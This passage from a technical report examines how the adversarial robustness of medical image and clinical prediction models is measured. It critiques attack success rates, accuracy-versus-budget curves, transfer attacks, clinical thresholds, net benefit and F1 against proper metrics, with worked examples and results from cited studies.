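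The true robust accuracy in this example is between 0.20 and 0.50, because patients 1, 7 and 8 are unresolved. The attack didn't fool the classifier on these patients within the budget, but the proof doesn't rule out that a better attack would. A low certified accuracy can therefore mean that the proof method is too conservative. A proof that uses randomized smoothing also covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

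### Five success rates for one attack

The attack in this example turns three correct diagnoses into wrong ones (patients 2, 3 and 9). Its success rate depends on what counts as a success and which patients are in the denominator.

| What counts as a success | Denominator | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A right diagnosis becomes wrong | 8 patients diagnosed correctly before the attack | 0.38 |
| A right diagnosis becomes wrong | All 10 patients | 0.30 |
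| The diagnosis is wrong after the attack | All 10 patients | 0.50 |
| The classifier newly misses a disease | 3 diseased patients diagnosed correctly before | 0.67 |
| The classifier newly raises a false alarm | 5 healthy patients diagnosed correctly before | 0.20 |

The rate of 0.50 includes two errors that the classifier made without any attack. If the classifier had been wrong about everyone before the attack, an attack that did nothing would have a success rate of 1 by this definition.

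With more than two classes, an attack's success rate depends even more on its goal. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, the attack made the classifier mislabel 14 of 50 COVID-19 patients, but only one of them as normal. The success rate is 28% if any wrong label counts, but 2% if the goal is to get a COVID-19 patient labeled normal.

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues argue in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (April 2026) that the success rate is an incomplete measure. They ran seven attacks on seven networks and four medical image datasets, with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The success rate barely correlated with three measures of how much the attack changed the image (absolute correlation at most 0.17).

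Curl and colleagues' conclusion is right because a success rate doesn't measure how large a perturbation the attack needed, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. They counted every misclassified image as a success, and they used networks trained on everyday photographs without training them further on the medical images, so the networks probably mislabelled most images before any attack. A network that guessed at random among the nine tissue types in PathMNIST would have a "success rate" of 89% with no attack.

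That would explain why the success rate barely changed when the budget grew sixteenfold. It stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for convolutional networks attacked through a substitute, and between 91.4% and 92.8% for transformers. The results don't include accuracy before the attack, so we can't tell how many of the errors the attacks caused.

### Curves of accuracy against budget

A single budget can hide important differences between classifiers. In the kidney cancer experiment, for example, the transformer's large advantage at a tiny ε had almost disappeared at ε = 0.1. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, point out that researchers often test a defence only at the budget they used to train it. They propose plotting accuracy against the budget and reporting the area under the accuracy curve (AUAC):

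$$\text{AUAC} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \text{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon.$$

Each patient counts towards accuracy until the budget reaches the smallest perturbation that changes the diagnosis. The area is therefore the average of these smallest perturbations, each capped at the maximum budget, divided by that maximum. For the ten patients, AUAC is 45/120 = 0.38 with a maximum of 12 and 26/40 = 0.65 with a maximum of 4, so it is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the maximum. On small everyday photographs, Bouniot and colleagues used maximums of 16 and 30 levels, because they judged the perturbation visible above 16 and the object hard to recognise above 30.

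Papers sometimes shorten the name of this area to "AUC", which is easy to confuse with the area under the ROC curve. The axes show which one a paper means. An ROC AUC of 0.5 means that the classifier ranks patients no better than chance, but a classifier with an area of 0.5 under the budget curve might still be right about every patient at small budgets.

Another option is to report the smallest perturbations directly. Their median is 4 levels for all ten patients, 2 for the diseased and 6 for the healthy, so in this example hiding a disease is easier than causing a false alarm. PGD with a fixed budget shows only whether that attack could fool the classifier within the budget. Attacks such as FAB and Carlini–Wagner search for the smallest perturbation, but they can miss it, so the distances they report may be too large.

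### What a failed attack shows

One misclassified image within the budget proves that a patient's diagnosis is vulnerable. If an attack finds none, we know only that the model classified the images it tried correctly. If each pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale image can move by up to four levels in either direction, the number of possible images has almost 48,000 digits. Twenty steps of PGD from ten starting points would try 200 of them. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper estimate of robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it.

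Several checks reduce the chance that the estimate is far too high. They come largely from three papers: *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020).

- **Steps and restarts.** The tester should keep adding steps until accuracy stops falling, and start from several random points. If one run has a 30% chance of finding a weakness, ten independent runs have a 97% chance.
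- **Several attacks.** At least one should work without gradients. A patient counts as robust only if every attack fails. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on patients 2 and 3 above, and another on patients 3 and 9. Each leaves an accuracy of 0.60, but together they show that robust accuracy is at most 0.50.
- **Attacks adapted to the defence.** If a hospital blurs each image before classifying it, the attacker should calculate the perturbation for the blur and the network together.
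- **Comparisons between results.** When the attacker has the weights, many small steps should do at least as much damage as one large step, and a direct attack should do at least as much as one made on a substitute network. Success should also grow with the budget, which didn't happen with the AI-image detector.

### A COVID-19 audit whose accuracy rose

The COVID-19 audit doesn't pass the last of these checks. It attacked a DenseNet with a one-step method at 15 evenly spaced budgets, using the same 150 chest X-rays each time. These are some of the results:

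| ε | 0 | 0.021 | 0.043 | 0.064 | 0.107 | 0.150 | 0.300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.3% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 43.3% | 34.7% |

The paper says that accuracy "declined monotonically", but it rose from 62.0% to 64.0% between the first two attacks, when the budget doubled to ε = 0.043. The difference is only three images, but sampling error can't explain it because the images were the same and the attacker could have reused the smaller perturbations. A likely cause is that the one-step attack always moves the full distance, so it can jump over a nearby image that the network would misclassify. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.043 is therefore at most 62.0%.

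The other end of the curve also suggests a weak attack. Accuracy at ε = 0.300 is 34.7%, which the paper calls "complete collapse" because random guessing among three classes would score 33.3%. But an attacker who has the weights and can shift each pixel by almost a third of the brightness range should be able to push accuracy well below chance. PGD often brings it to zero with far smaller budgets.

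The finding that the network is fragile still holds, because even a crude attack lowered its performance by 27 percentage points. But these problems mean that the curve probably understates the damage at every budget. The paper calls 0.021 the "clinically critical threshold", but that was the smallest budget tested, so the curve can't show where the damage begins.

The audit's test of defences has a similar limitation. Classifying five slightly shifted or flipped copies of each attacked image and taking a vote raised accuracy from 61.3% to 72.7%. The audit doesn't describe an attack designed to fool all five copies at once, so the real benefit of voting could be smaller.

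### A perfect score in a security benchmark

In the second case, two classifiers appeared to lose nothing under attack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested whether AI agents could follow written instructions to audit a medical prediction model. The audit combines four results into a security score out of 100. The largest component, with 35% of the weight, is 1 minus the fall in AUC under FGSM. Two "hardened" models, one for breast cancer and one for deaths in intensive care, scored a perfect 1.0 on that component.

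Both are XGBoost models, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree compares measurements with cut-offs. The model's score doesn't change until a measurement crosses a cut-off, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives FGSM no direction in which to change the input.

The audit therefore attacks the trees indirectly. It trains a logistic regression model on 30% of the training data, uses that model's gradient to choose the direction of the attack, and gives the altered records to XGBoost. Because logistic regression is linear, the direction is the same for every diseased patient and the opposite for every healthy one. The audit tries only one altered record for each of 100 patients.

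Eniolade acknowledges that the AUC of 1.0 could mean either that adversarial training made the models robust or that the logistic regression pointed the attack in a useless direction. Eniolade says the evaluation can't separate these explanations, but later says the result confirms that the defence is effective against this attack. Even that narrower claim lacks a comparison, because the benchmark has no XGBoost model without adversarial training. The result shows only that a one-step attack transferred from a different kind of model did not lower AUC.

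A search that uses only the model's outputs would work on trees and would be a much better test. If a stronger attack reversed the breast cancer model's ranking, its security score would fall from 90.41 to about 55, and the verdict would change from "production" to "not recommended".

The formula also scores collapsed models too highly. According to the paper, a model whose AUC falls from 1.0 to 0.5 scores near 0, but the formula gives 1 minus 0.5, which is 0.5. The benchmark's breast cancer random forest scored 0.521, which means its AUC fell from above 0.99 to about 0.52. That is little better than guessing, yet the model received about half the marks for this component and an overall verdict of "conditional". Like the F1 losses in the pathology benchmark, this measure favours models whose scores were already low before the attack.

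Another component is meant to show how far patients are from the decision boundary. The audit moves each patient's record towards the nearest patient with the opposite diagnosis, in up to 100 steps of 0.05, and counts the steps until the prediction changes. This measures distance in only one direction, which can be much longer than the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The result also depends on the units: the breast cancer data include the area of cell nuclei, which is often in the hundreds, while 100 steps cover a distance of only 5. All three breast cancer models scored at least 0.97, including a logistic regression model, even though FGSM had almost completely reversed that model's ranking of patients.

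Two of the AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, earned full marks in all 18 of their runs. Full marks required matching the reference results, so an agent could earn them by reporting 1.0 for a hardened model, and would get no credit for pointing out that the attack might have failed.

### Datasets, labels and metrics in chest X-ray studies

Even a well-run attack may not show which classifier is more robust in general. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers and found that each tested only one chest X-ray dataset and that nine used only one network architecture.

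In their own experiments, they used 25 steps of PGD at ε = 1/255 to attack ready-made DenseNets, each trained on a different dataset. Because an X-ray can show several diseases, they measured how many of the network's top *k* labels matched the top *k* correct ones. The table compares a network trained on NIH images with one trained on PadChest images.

| Test images | Top 1, NIH network | Top 1, PadChest network | Top 3, NIH network | Top 3, PadChest network |
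|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.78% | 8.25% | 21.41% | 34.94% |
| CheXpert | 34.38% | 11.78% | 43.03% | 22.66% |
| PadChest | 3.31% | 12.06% | 13.88% | 53.59% |

The NIH network did better on CheXpert images and the PadChest network on PadChest images. On NIH images, which network did better depended on whether the metric used one label or three.

The correct labels are uncertain too. Radiologists disagree about X-rays, and CheXpert has a separate label for uncertain findings. An attack may change the network's answer to a diagnosis that another radiologist would have given. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest using several top labels partly for this reason.

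They also argue that some errors are more dangerous than others. In a second attack, they pushed each network towards diseases that rarely occur with the original one. Under one version of this attack, the NIH network's top-1 accuracy on NIH images fell to 2.69%. A network trained on a combination of datasets had the best top-1 accuracy, at 3.00%, while the PadChest network had the best top-3 accuracy and AUC. A network trained on the RSNA dataset had the smallest squared error, which would make it the most robust by that metric, but its top-1 and top-3 accuracies were both 0%.

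Some of these results also fail the checks. In one test, top-1 accuracy rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as the budget grew. The paper suggests that 25 steps may have been too few. Another possible reason is that the attack tried to increase the error across all labels, which doesn't always make the top one wrong. The combined network's top-1 accuracy was 4.78% under a direct attack but only 2.25–2.53% under attacks made on other networks, although the direct attack should have done at least as much damage. Ghamizi and colleagues say that earlier claims of a 100% success rate are "far from true", but their attacks were too weak to establish that.

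### Attackers who don't have the model

Most of the attacks in this report assume that the attacker has the network's weights. One objection is that few people outside a hospital or its software supplier would have them. *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2021) tested attackers who could neither see the target network nor submit images to it, so they had to develop their attacks on a substitute network.

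The perturbations were subtle, about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. The table gives results for detecting diabetic retinopathy, averaged over two attacks (FGSM and PGD) and two architectures. "Pretrained" networks started from weights learned on everyday photographs, and the others from random weights.

| Target network | What the substitute had in common with it | Clean AUC | Attacked AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
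| Pretrained | Architecture, pretraining and training images | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Pretrained | Pretraining and training images | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Pretrained | Training images only | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Random start | Architecture and training images | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Random start | Neither | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Random start | Neither, and the substitute had half as many training images | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Pretrained, small training set | Architecture and pretraining | 0.88 | 0.13 |

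The objection is partly right. When the attacker's substitute model had a different architecture and different training images, the attack lowered the randomly initialized network's AUC from 0.86 to 0.66. When the attacker also had half as many training images, the AUC fell only to 0.80. A test with full access to the weights would poorly predict what such an attacker could do.

But attackers can often guess a medical classifier's design, as Finlayson and colleagues pointed out. In the last row, the substitute was trained on none of the target's training images, yet the attack reduced AUC from 0.88 to 0.13, so keeping training images private may not protect a hospital whose classifier starts from a well-known public network. Both sets of images came from the same public collection, though, so a hospital whose images look different might be safer. The damage also varied by type of image. When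 the substitute and target shared the same architecture, pretraining and training images, AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.31 on chest X-rays and from 0.87 to 0.61 on lymph node tissue.

Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers keep design details private and consider avoiding standard architectures and pretraining if performance doesn't suffer much. Avoiding pretraining would hurt performance for retinopathy, where the pretrained networks had a clean AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.86 for those without pretraining.

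They also shuffled the pixels of each perturbation, which kept its size but destroyed its pattern. At the same budget, the shuffled versions left AUC at 0.85, close to the clean value of 0.86. This result casts doubt on the COVID-19 audit's claim that ordinary scanner differences and image compression might already endanger clinical systems because they change pixels by similar amounts.

Attacks crafted on a substitute model also need different checks. On the retinal images, FGSM reduced AUC to 0.44 and PGD only to 0.56. If the attacker had the target's weights, this would suggest a faulty PGD attack. But with a substitute, extra steps can fit the perturbation too closely to the substitute, so a single step sometimes transfers better.

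Full-access tests are useful even to a hospital that expects only outside attackers, because an outsider with the same perturbation budget can't do more damage than the best possible attack by someone who has the weights. High certified accuracy limits the damage within that budget regardless of what the attacker knows. A failed full-access attack is weaker evidence, since a more thorough one might have succeeded.

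## The clinical threshold and the cost of errors

An attack's success rate also depends on the threshold for diagnosing disease. A network with one output for "diseased" and one for "healthy" normally predicts whichever is more probable, so its threshold is 0.5. An attack that tries to change the prediction therefore tries to push the probability of disease across 0.5, but the hospital in the running example acts at 0.2. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) describes a fixed threshold of 0.5 as one option and setting the threshold from the relative costs of false positives and false negatives as another.

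### Attacks aimed at 0.5

The table shows how much the difference matters for the 50,176-pixel linear classifier described earlier, using one diseased patient with a clean score of 0.90 and one healthy patient with a clean score of 0.05. Each brightness level in the budget lets an attacker move the classifier's log-odds by about 0.98.

| Budget (levels) | Diseased score | Missed at 0.5? | Missed at 0.2? | Healthy score | False alarm at 0.5? | False alarm at 0.2? |
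|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | No | No | 0.12 | No | No |
| 2 | 0.56 | No | No | 0.27 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.32 | Yes | No | 0.502 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.15 | Yes | Yes | 0.73 | Yes | Yes |

At a threshold of 0.5, an attacker needs a budget of three levels either to hide the disease or to cause the false alarm. At the hospital's lower threshold, hiding the disease takes four levels and causing the false alarm takes only two. Lowering the threshold therefore gives diseased patients more protection from attack and healthy patients less.

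An attack's success rate at a threshold of 0.5 can even be the opposite of its effect at the hospital's threshold. Suppose all 180 true positives in the running example score above 0.5, and an attack stops once it has lowered each score to 0.49. Its success rate is 100%, but the hospital still flags all 180 patients. Another attack raises the scores of all 760 true negatives to 0.45. Its success rate is 0% because no label changes at 0.5, but the hospital now calls all 800 healthy patients positive.

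Attacks that skip patients who are already misclassified cause a further problem, because the threshold determines which patients are skipped. A diseased patient with a score of 0.3 is misclassified at a threshold of 0.5, so the attack skips that patient. At a threshold of 0.2, the same patient is diagnosed correctly, but the diagnosis is one of the easiest to overturn.

A tester can avoid this problem by subtracting the log-odds of the clinical threshold from the classifier's log-odds before running the attack. For a threshold of 0.2, this adds 1.39 to the log-odds and turns a score of 0.2 into 0.5. Alternatively, the tester can use the full budget on every patient, as for worst-case AUC, and apply the clinical threshold to the resulting scores.

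### Fixing the threshold before the attack

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that the threshold should come from medical considerations. Its example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% to decide on more extensive surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Choosing the threshold that maximises the sum of recall and specificity in the data would instead treat the two as equally important, which is almost never right in medicine.

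*Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020) allows developers to choose the threshold using only training data. If they adjust it on the validation data, the evaluation no longer measures how well the model and its threshold work on new patients. The guide covers ordinary validation, but the same reasoning applies to attacked data, where adjusting the threshold can hide a collapse.

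Suppose an attack lowers every patient's log-odds by 3, which leaves AUC unchanged. At a threshold of 0.2, the classifier now flags only patients whose clean score was at least 0.83. In this example, those are 70 diseased patients and 2 healthy ones.

| | Threshold | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Attacked, same threshold | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.998 | 0.51 |
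| Attacked, new threshold | 0.012 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The attack seems to have no effect at the new threshold of 0.012, but a hospital would have to use that threshold for everyone because it doesn't know which images an attacker has altered. Many healthy patients with unaltered images would then get false positives.

Some metrics reset the threshold automatically. Expected cost, for example, is a weighted sum of the shares of missed cases and false alarms, calculated at whichever threshold makes it lowest. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX on 894 patients, its expected cost stayed at 0.355, but the threshold used to calculate it moved from 0.06 to 0.15. An attack that shifted every score in the same way would also leave expected cost unchanged, though they weren't studying attacks.

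The highest F1 over all thresholds has the same weakness. After the missed-disease attack in the running example, F1 is 0.14 at the 0.2 threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0 would raise it to at least 0.33 by calling everyone positive. Even on clean data, maximising F1 would give the hospital a different threshold. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* proves that, for calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. Clean F1 is 0.86 at the 0.2 threshold, so the F1-maximising threshold would be at least 0.43.

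A hospital could have a good reason to let the threshold move. For example, it might have room to follow up exactly 220 patients. *Threshold Choice Methods* also describes choosing the threshold this way, to produce a set share of positive calls. If an attack shifted all the scores equally, the hospital would still pick the same 220 patients. But an attack that altered only some of the images could change who was picked. A test of this rule should apply it both before and after the attack.

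### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the threshold to put missed cases and false alarms on one scale. For *n* patients and a threshold *t*, it is

$$\text{NB}(t) = \frac{\text{TP}}{n} - \frac{\text{FP}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The last factor is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of finding a case. A hospital that acts at a risk of 0.2 is willing to follow up four healthy patients to find one diseased patient, so each false alarm counts a quarter as much as a true positive. On clean data, the running example has a net benefit of

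$$\frac{180}{1000} - \frac{40}{1000}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8} = 0.170.$$

This is as good as finding 170 diseased patients in 1,000 with no false alarms. The maximum is the prevalence, 0.2. The 20 missed cases reduce that by 0.02, although the formula doesn't show them, and the 40 false alarms reduce it by another 0.01.

A classifier's net benefit is usually compared with that of treating no one, which is always 0, and that of treating everyone, which is also 0 here because the threshold happens to equal the prevalence. After the missed-disease attack, the classifier has 18 true positives and 40 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.008. After the false-alarm attack, it has 180 true positives and 724 false positives, for a net benefit of −0.001. Either attack removes almost all of the classifier's value.

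*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives two conditions that explain these figures. A classifier beats treating no one exactly when its precision is above *t*, and it beats treating everyone exactly when the proportion of patients with disease among those it classifies as negative is below *t*.

| | Precision | Disease among patients called negative | Net benefit |
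|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.818 | 0.026 | 0.170 |
| Missed-disease attack | 0.310 | 0.193 | 0.008 |
| False-alarm attack | 0.199 | 0.208 | −0.001 |

Hoessly derives the conditions for ordinary validation, but they also hold for attacked counts because they depend only on algebra with the four counts. Under the missed-disease attack, the classifier is still barely useful because 19.3% of the patients it classifies as negative have the disease, just under the 20% at which the hospital would want to act. Under the false-alarm attack, it fails both conditions by less than a percentage point.

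With only 1,000 patients, a net benefit of 0.008 has a 95% interval of about −0.001 to 0.017. The test is therefore too small to show that the attacked classifier is better than no classifier, but the fall from 0.170 is too large to be sampling error.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that these plots usually include lines for treating everyone and treating no one. The lines matter because the same counts can be acceptable at one threshold and harmful at another. The next table assumes that no patient scores between 0.1 and 0.4, so the four counts are the same at all three thresholds.

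| | *t* = 0.1 | *t* = 0.2 | *t* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.153 |
| Missed-disease attack | 0.014 | 0.008 | −0.009 |
| False-alarm attack | 0.100 | −0.001 | −0.303 |
| Treat everyone | 0.111 | 0 | −0.333 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the false-alarm attack causes a seemingly modest loss, but the classifier's net benefit of 0.100 is below the 0.111 from treating everyone. The same attack is far more harmful at a threshold of 0.4, where a false alarm counts two-thirds as much as a missed case.

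Net benefit also correctly reflects the effects of the two attacks aimed at 0.5. At a threshold of 0.2, lowering the true positives' scores to 0.49 leaves net benefit at 0.170, while raising the true negatives' scores to 0.45 reduces it to −0.020. The perturbations that produce the worst-case AUC also produce the worst net benefit at every threshold, because they leave the fewest true positives and the most false positives.

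Like any single number, net benefit can hide which kind of error occurred. Among 1,000 patients at *t* = 0.2, an attack that makes the classifier miss 10 diseased patients and one that causes 40 false alarms each lower net benefit by 0.01. Net benefit also doesn't change when an attack moves scores without pushing them across the threshold, as attacks on confidence can do.

### Which metrics suit clinical use

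Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 metrics for models that support medical decisions (a version of the paper appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*). They wanted a metric to be "proper", meaning that no other predictions score better on average than the true probabilities. They also wanted it either to measure only statistical performance or to correctly account for the costs of errors. Seventeen metrics had both properties, 14 had one, and only F1 had neither.

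One objection to F1 is that it leaves out true negatives, which matter in diagnosis because each one is a healthy patient spared an unnecessary procedure. The area under the precision–recall curve also leaves them out. Accuracy, balanced accuracy and MCC include true negatives but are improper at most clinical thresholds.

The original ADNEX model underestimated risk, and recalibration brought its predictions closer to the observed outcomes.

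| ADNEX, threshold 0.10 | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Recall | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| Specificity | 0.643 | 0.415 |
| Accuracy | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| MCC | 0.625 | 0.480 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The correction made accuracy, F1 and MCC much worse. Net benefit hardly changed, because the benefit of the extra true positives roughly offset the harm of the extra false alarms.

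Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues are more tolerant of F1 in *Metrics Reloaded* (2022; published in *Nature Methods* in 2024). A consortium of 73 experts developed the framework, which guides researchers to a set of complementary metrics for each image analysis problem. The two papers share five authors, including Van Calster, so the disagreement isn't between two separate groups.

| Metric | Van Calster and colleagues | Maier-Hein and colleagues |
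|---|---|---|
| AUC | Recommended | Default metric across thresholds |
| F1 and its weighted versions | Inadvisable | An option for assessing a single class |
| Accuracy, balanced accuracy, MCC | Inadvisable | Options, depending on the problem |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | Inadvisable | Sometimes preferable to AUC |
| Calibration | Plot recommended | Add a metric if calibration matters |
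| Net benefit | Recommended | In the pool of suitable metrics |

Weighted versions of F1 let a developer give recall more weight than precision. This makes a false-alarm attack look milder, though it seems sensible when a missed disease is the worse error. In the running example, F2, which treats recall as twice as important as precision, is 0.53 after the false-alarm attack, compared with 0.33 for F1. Calling everyone positive would give an F2 of 0.56.

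Other medical guidelines favour F1 more strongly. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* calls F1 and MCC "particularly important for imbalanced datasets". *Presenting artificial intelligence, deep learning, and machine learning studies to clinicians* accepts AUC while a model is in development, but prefers MCC, F1 or the precision–recall area once the model is in use, on the grounds that AUC could overestimate performance. Neither guideline is presented as a reply to Van Calster and colleagues, who argue against this reasoning. They say that the precision–recall area is lower for rare diseases because it measures something different from AUC, and that the rarity of a disease doesn't determine how serious each error is.

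Defenders of F1 are right that AUC does not reflect the running example's low precision, which is only 0.27 at the 2% prevalence considered earlier. Net benefit does reflect it, falling from 0.170 to 0.006. It also counts false alarms using a weight the hospital has stated, whereas F1 uses a fixed weighting that no one chose for the disease in question.

None of this advice is about attacks. The main text of Van Calster and colleagues' paper doesn't discuss them, Maier-Hein and colleagues' steps for image classification don't include attacked images, and the two guidelines recommend F1 because of class imbalance. Applying the advice to attacked data is therefore an inference, and it suits some purposes better than others. The case against improper metrics applies in full when a developer compares two defences by their F1 at the 0.2 threshold, because a defence could raise its F1 by lowering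 everyone's score, even though it would then miss more disease. Balanced accuracy and MCC can still show whether an attack has made one classifier's decisions no better than guessing, if that is all the developer needs to know.

Researchers also disagree about the Brier score. Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that it is unsuitable for clinical use because only a narrow range of thresholds matters there. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) discusses this argument, shows that the Brier score is in effect an average of rescaled net benefit over all thresholds, and proposes averaging over only the relevant ones, such as 5% to 20%.

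The proposed restricted average can respond differently to an attack than the ordinary Brier score does. If an attack lowered the predicted risk for the running example's 180 true positives from 0.95 to 0.55, the ordinary Brier score would rise by 0.036, but no decision would change at any threshold from 5% to 20%, so the restricted average would stay the same. That is appropriate for a hospital that uses the predictions only to decide whom to follow up, but a doctor who tells patients their risk would give 180 of them the wrong figure.
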